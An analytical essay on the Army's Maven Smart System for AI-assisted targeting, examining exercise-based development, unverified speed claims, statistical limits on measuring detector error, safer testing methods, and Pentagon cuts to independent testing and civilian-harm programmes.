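Scarlet Dragon began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the 18th Airborne Corps' headquarters. While the corps was developing MSS, it held the exercises on a 90-day cycle. They now take place three times a year, according to *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, published by the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name for itself).

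As Probasco describes it, officers first set goals for the software rather than detailed requirements. Companies then wrote or changed the software, and the programme sometimes gave several of them the same task to see whose version was best. Soldiers tried the results in exercises that went from simulations to live fire. The companies' engineers worked beside the soldiers, taught them to use the system and noted which features they found useful or frustrating. Those notes guided the next 90 days of work. At least 21 companies took part, including one that ran continuous tests.

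Each failure mattered less because the next event came soon. Major Adam Schinder, an Army observer, said that frequent events let the corps take on small problems with less stress and "just try something out". A unit with one big exercise a year has more reason to hide a fault or work around it, because its next chance to try a fix is far away.

General Michael Kurilla, who then led the corps, judged the developers by how efficient targeting became, not by whether they had delivered planned features. This left them free to abandon bad ideas. It also gave them more reason to improve efficiency than anything else, which may be why most of the published results are about speed and staffing.

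The corps also checked the detections. Its deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, said in August 2024 that people stood over the analysts as the software labelled something a tank and the analyst confirmed it. He says in AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey* that the corps measures itself against a 2020 baseline every 90 days and improves each time.

The corps should therefore have almost four years of measurements from before that speech. If they cover accuracy, they would be better evidence than anything in the table, but the corps hasn't published them. Cogbill gave MSS a "C" and said officials would welcome any system that performed better. He also listed battle damage assessment among the things the corps needed to improve.

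### From 743 minutes to under one

The first exercise with a real target took place in December 2020. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that soldiers and Marines used commercial satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank standing in the open. The system passed the data to a Marine missile unit, which hit the tank. Cogbill said this "digital target pass" took 743 minutes, or more than 12 hours, and that by August 2024 the corps could do it in under a minute.

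Much of the gain probably came from connecting the two services' systems, so nobody had to copy the data from one to the other. It's unclear whether both times cover the same steps. If the 743 minutes included searching the image and getting approval, while the later time covers only sending the message, the comparison exaggerates the improvement.

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth of the NGA made a more modest claim about a more clearly defined task. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) quotes him as saying that one targeting cell cut the time "from sensing to target engagement" from hours to minutes during an exercise. That is still a large gain, and the measured time includes the steps in which people check the target.

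Neither claim is about accuracy. On a real battlefield, an inflatable tank is a decoy, and a system that passed one to a missile crew as a target would have made an error, even if it did so in under a minute.

### Twenty people and two thousand

According to Probasco, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many officers regard that cell as the most efficient in US history. Whitworth later said the corps had exceeded its performance. Even matching it with so few people would be a hundredfold gain in productivity, but neither Probasco nor Whitworth specifies what "performance" means. It could be targets per hour, time per target or something else.

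The 2003 cell was working in a real war, with aircraft to keep apart and civilians near its targets, whereas the corps achieved its result in exercises. Computers, networks and satellites also improved enormously between 2003 and 2024, so even if the conditions had been the same, we couldn't attribute the whole difference to MSS. I expect a cell of 20 people using MSS would do much more than the same 20 without it, but how much more isn't public.

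### What happened on deployment?

The corps also changed the software during a real deployment. Its officials told GAO that they had developed 62 updates in ten months, or about one every five days. The deployment was very probably the one to Germany in 2022, when the corps was passing information on Russian equipment to Ukraine, although GAO says that one lasted nine months. The 90-day cycle would have allowed only three full rounds in ten months. This difference is good evidence that live operations produce requests faster than exercises do.

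It is weaker evidence that the system improved. The officials reported a 600% improvement in "software efficiency", but GAO doesn't define the term. An update can also fix a fault, add a button or undo the previous update. The deployment supported combat, since the Ukrainians were doing the shooting, but the Americans would often have had to rely on others to learn what was actually at a location.

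GAO also reports that the corps' targeting team processed 55 targets a day in support of an operation. Officials believed that more advanced AI could eventually raise this to 5,000. Accounts of the war with Iran also cite 5,000 targets a day, but in GAO's report the figure was a forecast.

The Pentagon's digital and AI office runs a similar series, the Global Information Dominance Experiments, about every three months. It had run 12 by the time of the GAO report, using live data on operational networks. Central Command told GAO that tools from one of the experiments let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. CSIS's explainer on MSS cites the same report, so this is another possible source of its claim of a tenfold increase in strikes.

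Some equipment goes straight from trial to use. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that after a large Army exercise in April 2025, officials left some new data-sharing nodes in place for real operations in the Pacific. This saves time, but an exercise can then serve as the final test even if its organisers did not design it as one.

Other units don't automatically benefit from this practice. GAO found that the organisers often collected lessons but didn't share them widely, and corps officials said the lack of written guidelines made their method hard to copy. In 2025 another Army headquarters, V Corps, still named its use of MSS among the challenges of a command-post exercise, according to the U.S. Army's *V Corps Conducts CPX 1 in support of Swift Response 25*. Repeated use by one corps can improve the software for everyone, but each new staff has to learn how the software behaves and where it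 is weak unless somebody has written this down.

### The December 2025 exercise

The Scarlet Dragon exercise of December 2025 mostly tested data connections between systems. At Fort Bragg in North Carolina, crews practised loading a HIMARS rocket launcher onto a transport aircraft, driving it off and firing quickly, using targeting data sent through MSS. Radars and short-range air-defence vehicles tracked Apache helicopters and drones and sent the data to the corps' headquarters, to see whether troops on the ground could get earlier warning.

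The official account gives no times or error rates. Sean Benson, an imagery technician with the corps, said he liked that the exercise had no fixed schedule or required results, and that the team would try any idea that seemed promising. This is a sensible way to discover what users need, but it makes it hard to tell whether the detectors have improved since the last exercise, because that comparison requires repeating the same test.

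### The Pentagon's case for speed

In January 2026 the Pentagon made fast learning an official aim in its AI strategy, a memo from Pete Hegseth to senior leaders and commanders (Department of War, 2026). Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes him as writing that "speed wins" and that the department must treat the length of its development cycles and its rate of adoption as decisive. In his view, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment usually means how well a system does what people intend.

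If these systems improve only through use, as operators say, then delaying their use delays their improvement, and an opponent who starts earlier may stay ahead. General Chris Donahue, who led the 18th Airborne Corps during its deployment to Europe, told Manson, "Your adversaries are going to choose for you that you have to do this."

Hegseth compares two risks without estimating either, and which is greater surely depends on the task. An imperfect model that drafts supply reports does limited harm while its users find the faults. A labeling error that wastes a practice rocket in an exercise can kill a family in combat, so the case for moving fast is much weaker in combat unless the system has already done well in a safer setting.

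One member of the Maven team has argued that delaying these systems also kills people. Kraus quotes a LinkedIn post claiming that the ten civilians killed by a US drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if Google's resistance hadn't held up AI for drone video. This is possible but hard to believe, because the Americans had already been watching the car for hours. They misjudged what the driver was doing, and a detector that labels cars wouldn't have corrected that mistake.

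The strategy's effect on testing could matter more than its wording about risk. According to Air University, Hegseth has said that barriers in areas such as data sharing, contracting, and test and evaluation are "now treated as operational risks". He set up a team with authority to waive requirements that aren't in law. Testing could become faster and better if the team removes duplicate paperwork, but if it removes the tests themselves, operators will have to find the faults in the field. Two months later, Steve Feinberg asked for rigorous testing standards in a memo on MSS, so the Pentagon hasn't formally given up on testing.

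A critic writing in Inkstick objects that the strategy measures success by how quickly the military adopts technology, not by reliability or performance. Hegseth's emphasis on adoption rates partly supports this objection. The number of MSS users shows that the software is available and probably has some use, but that number would rise just as fast if commanders ordered their staffs to log in.

### Training on Ukrainian combat data

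Ukraine is the best example of learning from combat itself. On 12 March 2026 its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allies could train AI for drones on its battlefield data (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). The data include millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights (The Decoder, *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models*). DW reports more than two million hours of video, with over five terabytes arriving every day.

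Partners can train models on the videos but can't take copies away, so they keep returning to Ukraine, where they also get newer footage as the fighting changes. Steckler and Winter-Levy argue that peacetime exercises and simulations can't reproduce a live battlefield on this scale. They add that American and Israeli combat data come largely from overhead surveillance and from wars against much weaker opponents, so they can't replace footage of two large armies fighting each other.

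Much of the video still needs human work before a detector can learn from it. At 25 frames a second, two million hours contain about 180 billion frames, so 5 million labelled frames would be only about one in 36,000. The gap is less serious than it sounds, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The data will probably also help some systems more than others. Ukraine's main aim is to build drones that can reach a target without a pilot, and footage from a small drone near the ground won't help much in training a detector for satellite images.

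No published figures show how much training on this data improved any model's accuracy. Steckler and Winter-Levy report that drone missions are succeeding more often as crews add specialised vision models, but better drones and pilots could explain some of the improvement.

Ukraine's arrangement also weakens one version of the operators' argument. The drones record video whether or not an AI model is helping to choose the target, and developers can train models on it far from the front. An armed force can therefore learn a great deal from combat without letting an unproven model influence a strike. Recordings are much less useful for finding a broken data link or teaching an officer when to doubt the software, but most of the evidence on those problems comes from exercises, where an officer's mistakes don't kill anyone.

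## What can field use not teach, and what would testing add?

Field use improves a targeting system only if somebody finds and records its errors. If a detector labels a fuel tanker as a launcher and an analyst notices, developers can correct the model. Otherwise the error is recorded as a success, and the next version of the software may be trained on it.

Repeated use is a good way to find faults that are hard to miss, such as a broken data link that stops a message from arriving or a program that runs slowly. This may be why such faults make up so much of the operators' evidence. But nothing similar alerts operators when a truck that burned 200 kilometres away had the wrong label.

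### Which nominations does anyone check?

Suppose MSS nominates 1,000 vehicles as launchers. Commanders strike 400 of them, and troops or investigators later reach 100 of the sites and establish what was there. Ten of the 100 were not launchers. The system's error rate for those 100 nominations is 10%, but its error rate for the other 900 could be very different.

Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. People learn the truth about only some cases, and earlier decisions determine which ones.

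The 10% error rate among the 100 checked strikes may not apply to the 300 unchecked ones, depending on how the 100 came to be checked. If advancing troops came across the sites, those sites were probably near the front, where real launchers are common. The error rate would then be higher for strikes deep in a province full of ordinary trucks. If investigators went because residents had reported deaths, 10% could be too high for the unchecked strikes.

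The 600 vehicles that nobody struck should have a higher share of wrong labels than the struck ones, because staff probably rejected some whose labels looked doubtful. Others may have been real launchers that drove away, were ranked too low, or were rejected by an overcautious reviewer.

| Group | Nominations | Wrong labels possible | Wrong labels in one plausible case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struck and checked | 100 | 10 | 10 |
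| Struck, not checked | 300 | 0 to 300 | 60 |
| Never struck | 600 | 0 to 600 | 180 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10 to 910 | 250 |

The checks alone are compatible with any overall error rate from 1% to 91%. If 20% of the unchecked strikes and 30% of the unstruck vehicles had wrong labels, as assumed in the last column, the overall rate would be 25%. These figures exclude the launchers the detector missed, because they were never among the 1,000.

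Choosing the 100 sites at random would solve much of the problem. Ten errors among them would then put the error rate for all 400 strikes at roughly 5% to 17%. But many sites in a war are behind enemy lines, so staff mostly have to judge them from the air.

### Can damage assessment find the mistake?

Analysts who write a battle damage assessment may copy the object's identity from the target record, because their main task is to judge whether the weapon destroyed it. The object may also be harder to identify in the new images than in the old ones, since fire can destroy the tube or tank that would have distinguished a launcher from a tanker. If the new images are also taken from overhead, they have the same poor view that caused the original mistake.

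Suppose 100 strikes hit 90 launchers and 10 tankers, and analysts report "launcher destroyed" for 95% of the launchers and 80% of the tankers. The analysts have questioned only two of the ten tanker strikes, so a headquarters that counts the mistakes it has found would record an error rate of 2% instead of the true 10%. Each confirmation is also weak evidence, because it raises the probability that a given truck was a launcher only from 90% to about 91%.

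A headquarters could improve on this by showing some analysts the images from before and after the strike without the original label and asking them to identify the object. They might still mistake a tanker for a launcher, but the original label wouldn't influence their answer.

Aerial images are even less useful for finding out who died, because a collapsed roof hides the people under it. The Intercept (2026) reports that in May the US commander of the war with Iran dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said the United States had no means to corroborate reported strikes on hospitals and schools. If it had no such means, a low number of confirmed errors in that war could mean few errors or few checks. NPR's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) reports that scores of incidents deserve at least an initial review, though many involve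 Israeli strikes.

### Retraining on approved targets

Developers can retrain a detector on analysts' decisions to accept or reject its labels, as they did with the 18th Airborne Corps. This works well when the analysts are right. But if 100 of the 1,000 nominated vehicles are tankers and reviewers catch half of them, the new training data will contain 50 tankers labeled correctly and 50 labeled as launchers. A model trained on this data will tend to give similar tankers a score of about 0.5, and many will still appear on the map.

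Training can average out some random labelling mistakes, but these mistakes probably aren't random, because reviewers are most likely to miss the tankers that look most like launchers. The model most needs correct examples of those same tankers.

Approvals can also mislead the people measuring the system. In this example, reviewers approve 950 of the 1,000 nominations. A headquarters that counted every approval as a correct nomination would report 95% precision, although the true figure is 90%. If reviewers were busier the next year and caught only 30 of the 100 tankers, reported precision would rise to 97% even though the detector had not changed. A rising approval rate could therefore result from either better software or less careful review.

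Developers can guard against this by keeping a separate set of test images whose labels come from better evidence, such as ground inspections. Analysts' approvals should never go into that set.

### How many checked cases are enough?

Even perfect checks show little if there are too few of them. When *n* independent cases contain no errors, the 3/*n* rule mentioned earlier gives the usual 95% upper bound on the error rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For small rates, that is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

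| Checked cases, all correct | The error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 cases with no errors, or about 4,700 with one.

A headquarters needs far less evidence to find out that a detector is poor than to establish that it is excellent. If 10% of the detector's nominations are wrong, 30 random checks have a 96% chance of including at least one mistake.

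Exercises alone are unlikely to supply that evidence. If a series like Scarlet Dragon ran three times a year with 50 vehicles each time, collecting 3,000 cases would take 20 years. The war with Iran involved more than enough strikes, but someone would have had to check a random sample of 3,000.

The cases also have to be independent, and 3,000 video frames of one truck are closer to one case than to 3,000. Twenty trucks from the same unit, under the same nets and in the same light, count as fewer than twenty independent cases. Conditions also matter, since 3,000 correct labels in a desert don't put an upper limit on the error rate in snow.

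A software change can weaken the evidence gathered on earlier versions, depending on what it alters. The 18th Airborne Corps made an update about every five days during its deployment. If staff had checked four cases a day, they would have had only 20 for each version. Even with no errors, 20 cases would show only that the error rate was below about 15%. Retraining a detector means repeating most of its tests, but adding a button doesn't affect the evidence about the detector.

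### Is it acceptable to learn from strikes?

The moral objection to improving targeting software through combat use is that it exposes civilians to harm for the sake of improvements that help others. Volunteers in a medical trial agree to take part and can leave, and an independent board can stop the trial if too many are harmed. A family living where the software is used has not agreed to take part, won't benefit from the next version, and may have no way to report a mistake. On this view, the practice is wrong even if later versions save more lives than were lost because of the early ones.

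Operators can reply that nobody orders a strike to train a model and that the strikes would happen anyway. Older methods also kill civilians, as in the 2015 bombing of the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital. Delay can kill civilians too, because a launcher that nobody finds can fire on a city. The objection also seems weaker when the mistakes endanger the people the army is defending, as they often do in Ukraine.

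Pete Hegseth has argued for accepting more risk in weapons buying in general. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) quotes him as saying in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Getting equipment to troops sooner can protect them. But a fault in targeting software that nobody found before purchase becomes an operational risk once staff start using the software, and civilians bear part of that risk.

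Whether early use saves lives overall depends on numbers that nobody has published. Suppose the old method picks the wrong target in 5% of strikes, while the new system does so in 10% of its first 200 strikes and 4% afterwards. The new system would make 20 mistakes in its first 200 strikes, compared with 10 under the old method. After that it would make one fewer mistake per 100 strikes, so it would take another 1,000 strikes to offset the ten extra mistakes.

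That might look worthwhile in a long war, but the improvement depends on somebody finding the early mistakes. If developers could have learned the same lessons from recorded video, the ten extra strikes gained nothing. The operators' reply is therefore most convincing for lessons that safer methods can't teach.

### Safer ways to find errors

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
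|---|---|---|
| Test range | Precision and recall when organisers know every vehicle | Tricks the organisers didn't think of |
| Replay of past data | Whether a new version beats the old one on the same cases | What staff would have done with different output |
| Shadow use | Performance on current images | How the labels influence reviewers |
| Staged release | How staff work with the software on safer tasks | Errors particular to riskier tasks |
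| Random audit | The error rate among all nominations | Mistakes that the auditors' evidence shares |
| Incident reports | Rare and unexpected failures | How often failures happen |

Tests on a range give the most reliable results, but targets usually make up too large a share of the vehicles there. To copy a region where one vehicle in 200 is a launcher, organisers would need 1,990 other vehicles for every ten launchers. They could more practically measure recall and the false-alarm rate on a smaller mix of vehicles, then use Bayes' rule to calculate precision for the region.

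The staff need testing along with the detector. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, from the campaign group POGO, points out that operational testing should establish whether a weapon will be useful in combat, as well as whether it meets its technical specifications. For MSS, that could mean giving a real targeting staff a realistic number of nominations, some of them wrong, and a realistic deadline.

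Replay is much faster, because developers can run a new model on thousands of stored images overnight. However, the stored answers used to score the model can be wrong. If a tanker was archived as a "launcher" because of a mistaken damage assessment, a new model that correctly labels it a "tanker" will be marked wrong.

Shadow use means running a system on live data and recording its output without letting it affect decisions. It offers a rare chance to estimate how many targets both the system and human analysts missed. Suppose the software finds 50 launchers and analysts working without it find 40, with 30 in common, for a total of 60 different launchers. If later evidence confirms all 60, and the software and the analysts miss launchers independently, the estimated total is 50 × 40 ÷ 30, or about 67, which leaves about seven that neither found. The true number is probably higher, since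 a well-hidden launcher is hard for both to find.

Shadow use raises its own moral problem. If only the software detects a launcher that is about to fire, people could die because its output was kept hidden. A commander could let urgent warnings through and leave those cases out of the comparison.

In a staged release, staff might first use the software to decide where a drone should look, then to find vehicles inside known military bases, and only later to nominate trucks on public roads as targets. Before the release begins, the commander would set the error rate that would stop it, because there is less pressure at that point to explain bad results away.

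The Pentagon already has a version of this idea for counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo that allows interim or time-limited approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. The memo also stops the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. It doesn't cover targeting software, and applying the rule on repeat reviews to that software would require deciding whether a retrained model counts as a material change.

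A headquarters could audit a random sample of 300 of a month's nominations, including rejected ones, using analysts who haven't seen the first decision. These analysts would need newer images or other evidence, since reviewing the same images could repeat any original mistake.

Auditors could also plant false nominations in the reviewers' queue, with a lock to prevent any of them from leading to a strike. If reviewers caught 35 out of 50, their catch rate would be 70%, with a plausible range of about 56% to 81%. This would measure how well MSS users catch errors, which is currently missing, without anyone having to visit a bomb site.

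Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. An analyst who spots an outdated database entry, for example, can report it before anyone acts on the entry. But a month with ten reports could have had ten errors or a thousand, and an increase in reports may only mean that people have become more willing to speak up. Residents and aid workers also need a way to report errors, because they are often the first to know that a target was wrong.

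### What do the Pentagon's buying rules require?

Lugo and Davis (2026), two researchers at Purdue University, examined how well the Pentagon's rules for buying software suit AI. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, they invented a targeting program, modelled partly on Maven, that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. They followed it through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software, and did the same with an ordinary flight-planning program for comparison.

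They judged that the rules gave the targeting programme explicit guidance on testing, but only partial guidance on data, cybersecurity, maintenance after release and human oversight. Even for testing, much of the necessary detail is in supplementary guidance, and an office that overlooks it could rely on tests meant for software that always gives the same answer to the same input.

The Pentagon has general principles on accountability and on people's ability to override a system, but the pathway doesn't require a plan for human oversight, a specific review or a standard test of whether the oversight is adequate. A programme could move from planning to development without anyone verifying that operators will be able to override the system. Programme offices can add such a check themselves if they know they need it.

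The rules are also vague about when a drop in performance should lead to retraining, and they don't clearly require a record linking each release to its data and model. Without that record, investigators of a bad strike might not be able to tell which version produced the label. Lugo and Davis warn that offices could treat a changed model as an ordinary software update and skip the performance checks it needs. They propose a separate branch of the pathway for AI, with planning documents that specify what triggers monitoring, retraining or a return to an earlier version.

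The ratings come from one acquisition professional and concern an imaginary programme. The list of rules dates from November 2025. As a programme of record, MSS would probably follow this pathway, because the Pentagon requires it for software-heavy programmes. But its managers may already do more than the rules require.

### Cuts to the operational test office

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently judges how well new weapons perform before troops depend on them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 service members and to end its contractor support within a week. His reasons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025), were to save $300 million a year and remove redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons. A Pentagon spokesman told DefenseScoop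 that the decision also placed greater trust in the armed services, which run their own tests.

Counts of the original staff differ. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists civilian posts that add up to 89 before the order, 30 just after it and 45 in January 2026. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) gives 94 employees at the start, and Military Times gives 126 authorised civilian posts. By any of these counts, the office had about half its original staff or less in January 2026.

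The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some had finished testing or been cancelled, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. It is unclear whether MSS is among the 173. The reorganisation also eliminated the emerging technologies unit, though the office gained units for cyber and space.

Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes to follow, some outside their expertise, and that weapons with undocumented faults were more likely to reach troops. GAO described this as a risk and did not identify a case in which it had happened. Former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse without affecting safety. That is plausible if the services test well, but a service that wants a system quickly may test it less rigorously than others would.

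By August 2026, the office had also removed its public reports from its website. An official explained that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of US weaknesses from them (Military Times, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). This concern is reasonable for new reports but less convincing for those that had been public for years, since foreign governments have presumably kept copies.

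### What happened to the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence?

The law requires the Pentagon to run its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which still exists, although critics sometimes describe it as closed. Its staff fell from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept (2026). The centre belongs to a wider programme that placed experts in regional commands to study who was using a building, estimate how many civilians were nearby and sometimes argue against a strike.

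That programme shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026). Central Command said it needed at least nine, but its share had fallen from 16 to one when the war with Iran began.

The cuts also affected work on finding and recording errors. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the Army had stopped funding a data platform that was due to start storing reports of civilian harm in a standard format in October 2025. The Army also stopped funding instructors for red-team training, which teaches people to challenge plans and look for mistaken identifications. The Intercept reports that the centre is developing an AI assistant to speed up harm assessments. This tool could help with a backlog, but it would also need checking, especially if it used the same records as the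 original strike.

The programme was already struggling before the cuts. The DoD Inspector General also blamed slow hiring and weak guidance for delays, and found that the programme had not fully met any of its 11 objectives by the end of September 2025.

Officials have defended the changes. The Army's acting secretary called the programme redundant and recommended that Congress repeal the law behind it. The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, told the inspector general that the centre should reflect current leaders' priorities and that it complied with the law because it still had full-time staff. A spokesperson quoted in ProPublica's *Empty Seat* said the Pentagon considers civilian protection in all phases of planning.

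Many of the officers who used the programme disagreed. ProPublica reports that when Hegseth polled the commanders in early 2025, none chose to eliminate it. Nine chose to keep it running with 65% fewer staff, and two asked to keep all of it. Central Command warned that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". This is good evidence that commanders valued the work, but nobody has published a count of the errors it prevented, and it is unknown whether a full staff would have stopped the strike at Minab.

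In April 2026 Colby proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff and moving the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff, which works across all the services. Hegseth hadn't approved the plan by 31 August, according to Fadel and Bowman, and there has been no public sign of a decision since. The proposal covers investigations, reports to Congress and payments to people harmed, but it is unclear whether it would also restart the data platform.
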